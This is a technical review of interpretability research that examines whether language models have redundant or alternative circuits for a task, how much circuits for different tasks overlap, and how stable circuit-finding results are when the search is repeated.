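Ablating part of a model can expose a backup mechanism that takes over. A more direct way to look for alternatives is to find one circuit, then search again with a penalty for reusing its parts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses this method to test the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, its name for the common assumption in circuit research that a model performs each task with a single mechanism, or nearly so.

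### A search that avoids earlier circuits

The search builds on DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. DiscoGP gives every edge e a learnable number lₑ. At each training step it keeps the edge with probability σ(lₑ), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and sets the signal on every other edge to zero. The model's own weights never change. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce three losses:

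- Faithfulness: the circuit should give the same answers as the full model.
- Completeness: without the circuit, the rest of the model should rate the possible answers as equally likely.
- Sparsity: the average of σ(lₑ) over all edges should be low.

Once the search has found a circuit R, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* adds a fourth loss for the next run:

overlap = (sum of σ(lₑ) over the edges in R) / (number of edges in the model)

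The search then minimises

faithfulness + λₛ × sparsity + λ꜀ × completeness + λₒ × overlap

where the λs are weights that the researchers choose. Every edge carries the sparsity penalty, but an edge from R also carries the overlap penalty, so the search will reuse it only if it is especially helpful.

Yu and colleagues call the resulting circuits "sheaves". A sheaf has to do the task by itself, with every other edge set to zero. Zeroing the edges is a stricter test than replacing their values with average or contrasting ones, which they argue can still hold information about the original sentence.

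### How little the circuits overlap

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the search found two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289, that both produced the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, an intersection over union of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although the paper describes it as close to chance.

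The researchers repeated the search on Python documentation completion and on several grammar tasks, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing". With the penalty, pairs of circuits overlapped by 4.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit had an accuracy of at least 91%. Without it, circuits from two runs that differed only in their random seed overlapped by 18.5% to 26.4%. Most of the disagreement between circuits therefore appears even without the penalty. The pattern was similar in Pythia-160M, although accuracy on IOI was only about 80%.

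The circuits differ much less in their components than in the edges connecting them. The two IOI circuits each use around 70% of the model's components, and these sets overlap by 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes. Because the circuits mostly use the same components but connect them differently, intersecting their heads and MLPs would give a large set, while intersecting their edges would give a small one.

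The training objective also affects how much the circuits overlap. The researchers ran Edge Pruning on IOI with two losses. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the loss only required the right name, and by 34% when it required matching the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. Many of the alternative circuits match the model's answer but not the rest of its output.

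### The edges that every circuit shares

The researchers then ran the penalised search 20 times on IOI. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, 11 appeared in all 20. Twenty random sets of edges as large as these circuits would almost certainly share none. With only these 11 edges, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

By testing smaller sets of these 11 edges, the researchers found three that reached 86.7% accuracy by themselves:

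1. from the input tokens to the first MLP
2. from the first MLP to the value input of head 10.7
3. from head 10.7 to the output

A head's value input determines what information it moves, while its query and key inputs determine where it attends. In this circuit the query and key inputs receive nothing, so the head must attend equally to every token. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al.) studied the same head, 10.7, and found that it lowers the logits of words it attends to. This suggests how three edges can do the task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. A head that attends equally to every token would lower the logit of "John" more, so "Mary" would have the higher logit.

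If this is right, the circuit isn't a small version of the model's method. In the intact model, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct name, and it helps only after the search has removed the connections that determine where it attends.

The three edges are hard to avoid on the full task. Removing them from the penalised circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and no search that excluded all three found a circuit with an accuracy above 80%. In the full model, deleting any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%. This is strange because the edges form a chain, so deleting one should already stop whatever the chain carries. An accuracy of 31% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model tends to pick the wrong name.

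The paper nevertheless concludes that no edge is indispensable, because the search found good circuits without the three edges when it used only one sentence template at a time. This is weak evidence because the full task mixes sentences in which the correct name comes first with sentences in which it comes second, while within a single template its position never changes. A circuit can therefore succeed on one template by always outputting the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name is repeated.

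### The theorem on low-overlap circuits

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also proves that two circuits with little overlap can both be faithful, given four assumptions:

1. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, removed edges contribute zero, and the model has no normalisation layers.
2. On every prompt, the full model's top answer leads the next by at least γ, and each circuit's logits are within δ of the full model's, where δ is less than γ/2.
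3. On a given prompt, a circuit's effect on the logits is approximately the sum of separate contributions from its edges.
4. There are two sets of edges, overlapping by at most τ, whose total contributions differ by at most δ on every prompt.

Both circuits then have the same accuracy as the full model. Moving from the full model to either circuit lowers the top answer's logit by less than γ/2 and raises any other answer's logit by less than γ/2, so the top answer doesn't change.

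The theorem therefore assumes that two different sets of edges with matching contributions exist. Only experiments can show whether a real model contains such sets. The theorem also relies heavily on the second assumption, because two circuits that match each other could both be wrong.

The proof includes a counting argument that matching sets must exist when there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, because some circuits must then produce nearly the same output. With one edge counted for each head and MLP, GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size. The range of each logit is also divided into at least two bins. If we track two logits per prompt, 78 prompts allow at least 2¹⁵⁶ combinations of bins, and the argument no longer guarantees a match. The finer graph used in the experiments has many more circuits, but the number needed to guarantee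 a match also grows with every prompt.

### Alternative groups of neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) looks for alternative circuits by exhaustive testing, a method also used in toy networks, within small groups of neurons in language models. The study follows a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which the model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons.

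Yavuz wrote 20 questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B each answered 10 or 11 of them well enough to include. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential MLP neurons and replaced their values at the last token with those from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here "Simba", in 28 of the 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

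Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. Often, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions with two non-overlapping subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

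Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the gap between the logits of the right answer and the intermediate answer. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a gap below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger gap. This finding is preliminary because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the questions and models also differ in other ways.

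Simple addition could produce the same pattern. Suppose four neurons can each reduce the gap by 1.2. If the gap is 2, any two are enough to change the answer, so the four neurons contain two non-overlapping subsets that are each sufficient. If the gap is 4, all four are needed. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the size of the gap differs. The measured effects were close to additive. A scaled sum of single-neuron effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets.

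Two subsets can each change an answer without being separate ways to compute it. A subset that turns "Scar" into "Simba" is a blocking set for the right answer. In the toy network, {E} and {T₁} are separate blocking sets for task 1, but only because the task needs both, so neither can substitute for the other. The replacements in this study did more than disrupt the computation, since they typically raised the logit of the intermediate answer by about 4. But substituting values from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the gap, so part of the effect is disruption.

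Where Yavuz found no non-overlapping subsets, every two successful subsets shared at least one neuron. They didn't necessarily all share the same neuron, since sets can overlap in pairs and still have an empty intersection.

The neurons' effects transferred well to new wordings of the same question, and the ranking of subsets by effect was almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On other two-step questions, the same 12 neurons typically reduced the gap by only 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question. Intersecting the groups for different questions would therefore probably leave few neurons, even though all the questions require the same kind of reasoning.

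### Circuits that the model may not use

As in the XOR network with cancelling groups, a circuit that can do a task isn't necessarily one that the model uses. An optimiser that has to find a new circuit may build one from parts that do something else in the intact model. The three-edge IOI circuit seems to have been built this way.

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that pruning an untrained network with some masks makes it perform better than chance. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves that, for any given target network, a sufficiently large network with random weights contains a subnetwork that approximates it, under certain limits on the weights and inputs. That subnetwork exists because the larger network contains so many subnetworks, not because it learned the task.

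This can also happen in trained language models, according to a blog post titled *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The post tests a mask-learning method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studied models trained to have mostly zero weights. In one nonsense task, the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes (single elements of the model's activations) that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Circuit size was therefore some indication of a problem, but a small circuit with high accuracy was not enough to show that the model had learned the task.

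Some nodes also changed their function when the rest of the model was pruned. One node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original. In another circuit, a head that normally attends to a name attended equally to every token, much as head 10.7 must in the three-edge circuit.

The post's most convincing test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun that matches the first name. The two people in the training examples always had different genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied only on the second rule. But when the researcher ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 most successful runs, many of the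 circuits had learned the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability on these sentences.

A reader's comment on the post suggests how a search can do this. It can remove some of the parts whose effects would normally cancel, leaving an imbalance that happens to produce the right answer. This is a serious concern for *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which also learns masks and sets everything outside the circuit to zero. The paper argues that its alternative circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike dormant backups, but accuracy with the rest of the model switched off can't establish this.

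The problem also occurs outside pruning. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives constructed examples in which an intervention activates a hidden pathway and still seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Such cases are hard to recognise in a real network because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

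Some alternative circuits may still be real. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier studies in which models ran several algorithms in parallel for the same task. Such circuits are hard to distinguish from artifacts of the search.

### Controls

Running the same search on a model with random weights would be a useful control. If it found equally small and accurate circuits there, the circuits in the trained model would be weak evidence of what that model had learned. The "Random Init" baseline in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* randomises the starting values of the masks, not the model's weights. The paper also doesn't test its circuits on new sentence structures. Such a test could reveal shortcuts like the wrong pronoun rule.

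Yavuz compares each group with random neurons from the same layers, which rules out that any 12 neurons would have the same effect. A separate experiment on capital cities shows that this control isn't enough. Setting 12 chosen neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons seem to provide a nearly constant signal that the model depends on, with no detectable information about the particular question. Even so, for 8 of the 10 questions, two non-overlapping subsets of the group could each produce at least half of its effect.

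Researchers can also delete one circuit and see whether another takes over. The two low-overlap IOI circuits fail this test. Deleting the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the larger one's 1,289 edges in place, but the model then chooses the right name only 46% of the time. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the larger circuit can't work with the rest of the model switched on. In both cases, the larger circuit isn't an independent spare like B in the toy network.

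The search was unlikely to find such a spare circuit anyway. If a model had two fully separate circuits, deleting one would leave the other working. The completeness loss would penalise this and push the search towards a set whose deletion disabled both. The low accuracy after deletion is also partly a result of optimising for this loss, so it isn't independent evidence that each circuit is complete.

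*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a backup circuit more directly. It studies whether a model predicts a living agent, as in "The victim was rescued by the", or an inanimate cause, as in "The victim was crushed by the". In four models with up to 4 billion parameters, disabling the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1. With the first circuit removed, a second search found almost no backup. This is evidence against a backup on at least one task, although removing the first circuit may also have damaged components that a backup would need.

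Researchers can check for such damage by measuring how the deletion affects other tasks. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), several circuit-finding methods were good at disabling the target task but had negative scores when the scoring penalized damage to other tasks.

### What low overlap means for the intersection method

Even if some of the alternative circuits are artificial, they can still cause problems for the intersection method because a search can return them. The table shows how many edges every circuit shared as the researchers repeated the search on IOI.

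| Number of runs | Without the overlap penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 897 | 918 |
| 2 | 292 | 213 |
| 5 | 64 | 41 |
| 10 | 32 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 11 |

Without the penalty, the first five circuits had an average of 965 edges, but only 64 edges were in all five, even though the task, data and model were the same each time. Someone who saw so little overlap between circuits for five different tasks might conclude that the tasks used mostly separate mechanisms, but this result shows that circuits for a single task can overlap just as little.

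The size of the intersection can also depend more on which circuits the search returns than on which tasks are compared. Suppose two tasks could each use either of the low-overlap IOI circuits. The intersection would have 1,158 edges if the search returned the smaller circuit for both tasks, but only 96 if it returned a different circuit for each. A small overlap between tasks is therefore evidence of separate mechanisms only if it is clearly smaller than the overlap between repeated searches on one task.

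## What circuits for different tasks have in common

A large overlap between two tasks' circuits can be as ambiguous as a small one, because tasks can share components without sharing the capability a researcher is looking for. The first researchers to compare tasks usually found a lot of overlap and took it as a sign that models reuse mechanisms. Later studies added unrelated tasks, and their circuits often overlapped heavily too when the components were whole heads and MLP blocks.

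### Early evidence of reuse

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with a task that looks quite different. The model reads that a table holds, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. The paper uses the larger GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small does this task badly.

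Both tasks require the model to copy one of several words from the text, and it does so in similar ways. Some heads detect a repeated word, which is the subject's name in IOI and "pencil" in the colour task. Mover heads later copy a word to the output. Between these steps, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name in IOI, whereas "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the right colour in the colour task.

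Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78%) are in both. Four are only in the IOI circuit: three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the repeated name's logit. The other three, the content gatherers, are only in the colour circuit.

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the shared heads work the same way in both tasks. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The four IOI heads were active on these questions too, but their signal was noisy, and the inhibition heads didn't favour the wrong colours over the right one. Adjusting the four heads to behave as they do in IOI raised accuracy to 93.7%, and the mover heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit.

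This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78%, because it shows that the movers respond to the same kind of signal on both tasks. It also shows that the intersection method can miss heads that can serve both tasks. The intersection leaves out the inhibition heads because they weren't helping on the second task.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, chose three much more similar tasks: continuing a sequence of numerals, number words or months. They pruned GPT-2 small separately for each task, keeping at least 80% of its performance, and combined the three circuits into one graph. Removing any one of four heads from this graph lowered performance by more than 20% on every task.

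| Head removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −44% | −79% | −52% |
| 4.4 | −33% | −34% | −73% |
| 7.11 | −42% | −45% | −45% |
| 9.1 | −35% | −28% | −43% |

Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a sequence, head 7.11 passes this information to the last token, and head 9.1 attends to the most recent member. The MLP in layer 9 is then mostly responsible for producing the next member. The intersection method is meant to give short lists of shared parts like this one, with roles that make sense for all three tasks.

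The heads may matter less in the full model than this result suggests, because Lan and colleagues removed them from the pruned circuit, where any backups outside it were already missing. Their proposed algorithm also gives no role to head 0.1, which is in the first layer and could do general processing that many tasks use. Sequence tasks alone can't show whether this head is specific to sequences, because an unrelated task might need it too.

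"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" (2024) compared two circuits for the same task, one for prompts with instructions and one for prompts with worked examples. The circuits shared 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and the shared edges alone still did the task better than chance. So an intersection can work as a circuit, at least when only the style of the prompt changes. The overlap is lower by the usual measure, intersection over union, which can be at most 0.46 for these circuits.

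### How much overlap chance would produce

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. If the circuit for a second task were a random set of 26 heads, the two circuits would share about 4.7 heads on average (26 × 26 / 144). They would share nine or more about 2% of the time.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* uses the general formula. If circuits with a and b components come at random from a model with N components, the probability that they share exactly k is

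C(b, k) × C(N − b, a − k) / C(N, a)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The average overlap is ab/N. By this standard Merullo and colleagues' result is far above chance. Their circuits have 29 and 28 of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads, so random circuits would share about 2 heads instead of 25.

The chance value of intersection over union depends on the size of the circuits. If each contains a fraction p of the model, it is about

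p / (2 − p)

The overlap expected by chance is 0.01 for two circuits that each contain 2% of the model and 0.14 for two that each contain 25%. In the study of formal and functional tasks, edge-level circuits contained 0.7% to 3% of the edges on average, while circuits of heads and MLPs contained about 25% of those components. An overlap of 0.14 would therefore be around ten times chance for the edges but no better than chance for the heads and MLPs.

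Even so, circuits can easily overlap more than this baseline predicts, because circuit searches don't choose components uniformly. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, and only 26 are MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of components for each example, or about 24, usually 20 to 24 of them were MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 MLP blocks must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are, but the uniform formula predicts only about 2.

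A fairer baseline randomly draws as many components of each type as each circuit contains. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six of Li and Subramani's tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. The six circuits each contained between about 16 and all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. Random draws of those sizes would have about three blocks in common, so the circuits shared more blocks than chance would explain, but this overlap doesn't show what the blocks do.

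### Combining circuits with set operations

Mondorf and colleagues compared circuits and also tried combining them. Their small transformer learned ten operations, including copying a string, repeating it, reversing it, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end. They found a neuron-level circuit for each operation.

Most pairs of circuits had an intersection over union of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for copying and repeating keep about 13% and 20% of the neurons, and random sets of those sizes would have an intersection over union of 0.09. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42.

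However, a circuit that overlapped heavily with another task's circuit could still fail at that task. The reversing circuit solved only 1% of swapping problems. Cross-task faithfulness can also be misleading, because different operations often put the same symbol in the same position. On swapping problems, the copying circuit's faithfulness was 0.64 over the whole output, but 0.01 on the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols.

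Mondorf and colleagues used intersections only to measure overlap, so their study doesn't show what the shared neurons can do alone. The circuits they ran were unions of two circuits, in which they kept every neuron that was in either one and replaced the others with their average values on the first circuit's task. They scored these unions on accuracy, the share of output strings that were exactly right, not on faithfulness.

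| Union | Task | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Swap and repeat | Repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |

Some unions of two circuits can do tasks that neither circuit can do alone. Mondorf and colleagues see this as a sign of modularity, but they also suggest a simpler explanation. The full model can already do all ten operations, and adding neurons may push the circuit's activations towards those the model uses for another operation.

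In the last row, the union contains every neuron in the repeating circuit but can't repeat a string, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build a capability from task circuits. Either the added neurons interfere, or the circuit depended on the average values from its own task. If the neurons interfere, this is a real case of added components making a working circuit fail.

### Circuits for unrelated tasks

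Merullo and colleagues noted that the published circuit for an unrelated task, choosing a later year, shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. But researchers had found those circuits by hand, in separate studies. Li and Subramani applied the same automatic search to six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions.

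For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of components. The task's circuit consists of the components that were in at least half of these example circuits. They then measured two properties. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers. Specificity compares the effects of deleting different circuits:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy on a task after deleting its own circuit − average drop after deleting another task's circuit

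They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which changes how the gradient passes back through the network.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

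When circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, deleting another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as deleting the task's own circuit. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification (IOI) were identical, so the intersection method would lead to the conclusion that the two tasks use the same capability.

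A small specificity gap doesn't prove that two tasks use the same mechanism, because each Gemma circuit contains most of the model's MLP blocks, and a model without those blocks may fail at every task. Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random set meant to have the same mix of heads and MLPs. An exact match is impossible in Gemma 2 2B, because only about four MLP blocks are outside the circuit.

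Their next experiment is less exposed to this problem. For each pair of tasks, they separately deleted the components that the two circuits shared and those that only one had. This time, a component had to be in the circuit for every example. Deleting the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Deleting the components that belonged to only one task usually hurt the other tasks just as much, so those components weren't specific to their task either.

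For addition, by contrast, deleting the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, but only 25% on the other tasks. These components are the study's best candidates for an addition mechanism, and intersecting the six circuits would discard them. This isn't a fair test of the method, since no other task in the set requires arithmetic, but it does show that components found in only one circuit can be more informative than those shared by several.

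The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. The contrast between large and small components held under both methods, and when Li and Subramani replaced deleted outputs with averages instead of zeros.

### Tasks that should share a capability

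*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* comes closer to comparing tasks that draw on one capability. Its five "formal" tasks test the rules and vocabulary of English, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word. Its five "functional" tasks use language for something else, such as keeping track of objects or recalling a capital city. According to the research that motivated the study, formal tasks all activate one language network in the human brain.

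The researchers studied five models with two to eight billion parameters. For each task, they used the smallest set of top-ranked edges that had a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

| Pair of tasks | Median edge overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

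Circuits for formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with circuits for functional tasks. Some of the overlap among formal tasks can't be about grammar, because their circuits also overlapped by 0.09 on average with circuits for two tasks that don't involve sentences, symbolic arithmetic and repeating random tokens. The arithmetic circuit didn't overlap much with the circuit for choosing a later year either, although both tasks depend on the sizes of numbers.

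When the researchers intersected all the circuits, they found the "MLP backbone". Every MLP block was in every circuit, and nearly all the shared edges ran from one MLP to another.

After the researchers excluded the backbone, the circuits were at most half their previous size, while the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The drop in size is hard to explain if they removed only the edges common to all the circuits. The average circuit for coloured objects has 3% of the model's edges, so halving it means removing at least 1.5%, but the entire circuit for subject-verb agreement has only 0.71%. They may have removed every edge between MLPs. If so, we can't tell from the small change in overlap how much of it the common edges had caused.

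Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task, gave a more encouraging result. Grouping tasks by this measure put all five formal tasks in one cluster, more clearly for circuits made of whole components or neurons than for circuits made of edges. The measure gives more weight to the parts that matter most, while overlap counts every edge equally, so the formal tasks may share something that the intersection doesn't reveal. But the effect is weak for edge circuits, where a faithfulness of 0.11 means that a circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on the other task. A circuit can also score better because it leaves out components that push the model away from the right answer.

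### Tasks that share a format

The circuits for two tasks can also overlap because their answers have the same form. In Li and Subramani's RelP results, the circuit for the colour question overlapped with those for the ARC science questions by 0.46 to 0.86, some of the highest values in the study. The colour question only requires finding a colour in the text, while the ARC questions require knowledge of science, but in both the model must answer with the letter of the right option.

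*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty in its experiment. Heads chosen on symbolic problems also had an effect on problems written in ordinary language, which suggests the model reuses some of them. But both kinds of problem had yes-or-no answers, so the heads might weigh evidence in both cases or just help produce "yes" or "no".

A researcher looking for arithmetic could reduce this risk by varying the format, for example by asking for one sum in digits, another in words and a third as a multiple-choice question. But the model might then use different mechanisms for different formats, and the intersection might also leave out the components that do arithmetic.

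### How the size of the components changes the error

When circuits are made of large components, their intersection tends to include too much. For example, an MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. Suppose addition uses 50 of them and IOI uses a different 50. A search over whole blocks will put the block in both circuits, although the tasks share none of its neurons.

Using single neurons avoids this mistake but makes the opposite one more likely. If many neurons in a block do similar work, the highest-scoring ones may differ between examples. That would explain the low consistency of neurons in Li and Subramani's study. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to be in 85% of the example circuits instead of half, consistency was effectively zero. An intersection can therefore be empty even within a single task.

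A strict inclusion rule can produce the same result with larger components. RelP circuits made of heads and MLP blocks had almost no overlap between tasks when a component had to be in every example's circuit. Larger circuits have the opposite effect. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the specificity gap for EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

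Li and Subramani found that sparse features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons, even though each feature is supposed to represent one idea. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Average consistency was higher for features, at 17.3% compared with 9.4%, but most of the difference came from addition.

Their IOI result shows that a non-empty answer can mislead. They found 256 features that were in at least half of the example circuits. Deleting all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. But deleting the top 10% of features for each example separately reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples.

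### Datasets that mix several mechanisms

So far we have assumed that each task has one mechanism. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when that is false by searching Llama-3.1-8B for a circuit on a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about which object was in which box. They kept the top 5% of edges.

| Dataset used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on box questions |
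|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the addition circuit nor the box circuit can do the other's task, but the mixed circuit can do both. A researcher could not tell from the mixed circuit's scores that it contains two mechanisms. Of its edges, 15% are also in the addition circuit only, 55% in the box circuit only, 28% in both and 2% in neither.

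This happens because the search averages scores over the dataset. Suppose one edge scores 1 on half the examples and 0 on the rest, and another edge does the reverse. Both average 0.5, so both rank above an edge that scores 0.4 on every example. Averaging can also hide a mechanism, because an edge that the model uses on only 5% of the examples averages at most 0.05 and may miss the cut-off.

Li and Subramani's rule instead counts how many examples use a component. If a model uses three mechanisms equally often, each appears in a third of the example circuits. None reaches the threshold of half, so the task's circuit contains only what the three have in common. Counting could therefore miss all three mechanisms when averaging the same data could return them all.

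The intersection can therefore change with the mix of examples, even when the network stays the same. In the toy network, suppose the model uses A on most of task 1's examples and B on the rest, but always uses B on task 2. If averaging keeps both A and B in task 1's circuit, the intersection contains B, which looks like the model's usual way of doing both tasks. If examples that use B are rare, averaging drops B from task 1's circuit, and the intersection contains neither. A mixed dataset can help, because a circuit that includes both copies is more likely to share one with the next task's circuit.

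Real tasks seem to contain such mixtures. Rai and colleagues found seven pairs of variants of the same task where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. The median overlap for these pairs was 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs whose circuits worked in both directions. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.45 share about 62% of their edges, so circuits can have most of their edges in common even when neither works on the other's task.

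Rai and colleagues suggest separating the mechanisms by grouping the examples before searching for circuits. They record which edges have high attribution scores on each example, cluster examples with similar patterns, and find one circuit per cluster. In GPT-2 small, on a mixture of IOI and a task of continuing repeated sequences, the method produced seven clusters, each containing examples of only one task.

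Within a single task the results were less clear. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, clustering largely separated the variants, with all the IOI examples and 87% to 99% of the box questions falling into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits for the clusters showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven cases and a weaker one in another, while the circuits for random groups showed a division of labour in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random. The researchers also gave the algorithm the number of variants, which they would not know for a new task.

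## How much circuits change when the analysis is repeated

An intersection can be empty even when a network has only one mechanism for a capability and uses it on every task, because each search may miss part of the mechanism. Before attributing an empty intersection to redundancy, researchers need to know how much a circuit changes when they repeat the analysis.

### How missed components add up

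Suppose ten tasks share five components, the search on each task finds each component with probability 0.8, and the errors are independent. A component is in the intersection only if all ten searches find it, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. The probability that the intersection contains none of the five components is therefore (1 − 0.107)⁵, or about 57%.

| Chance that a search finds a component | Chance that the component survives ten tasks | Chance that all five disappear |
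|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1% |

Even with a detection rate of 0.95, all five parts of the mechanism survive only 8% of the time, so the result usually includes only some of them.

In practice the errors may not be independent. If each search either finds all five components or misses all five, the intersection is empty 89% of the time instead of 57%. If every search finds the same four components and misses the fifth, the average detection rate is still 0.8, but the intersection always contains those four.

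A faithfulness test should catch some of these errors, since a circuit that lacks an essential component will fail it. Searches are therefore most likely to miss components that contribute little or that other components can replace.

Nobody knows the true circuit in a language model, so we can't measure the detection rate directly, but we can estimate it roughly from the overlap between repeated runs. If every component has probability p of appearing in a run, two runs overlap by about p / (2 − p), the same formula as for random circuits. A detection rate of 0.8 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.67.

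### Repeating the search on new examples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this overlap for EAP-IG in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each the same size as the original and drawn from it at random, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all. They also tried newly generated datasets and reworded prompts.

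| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, choosing a later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |

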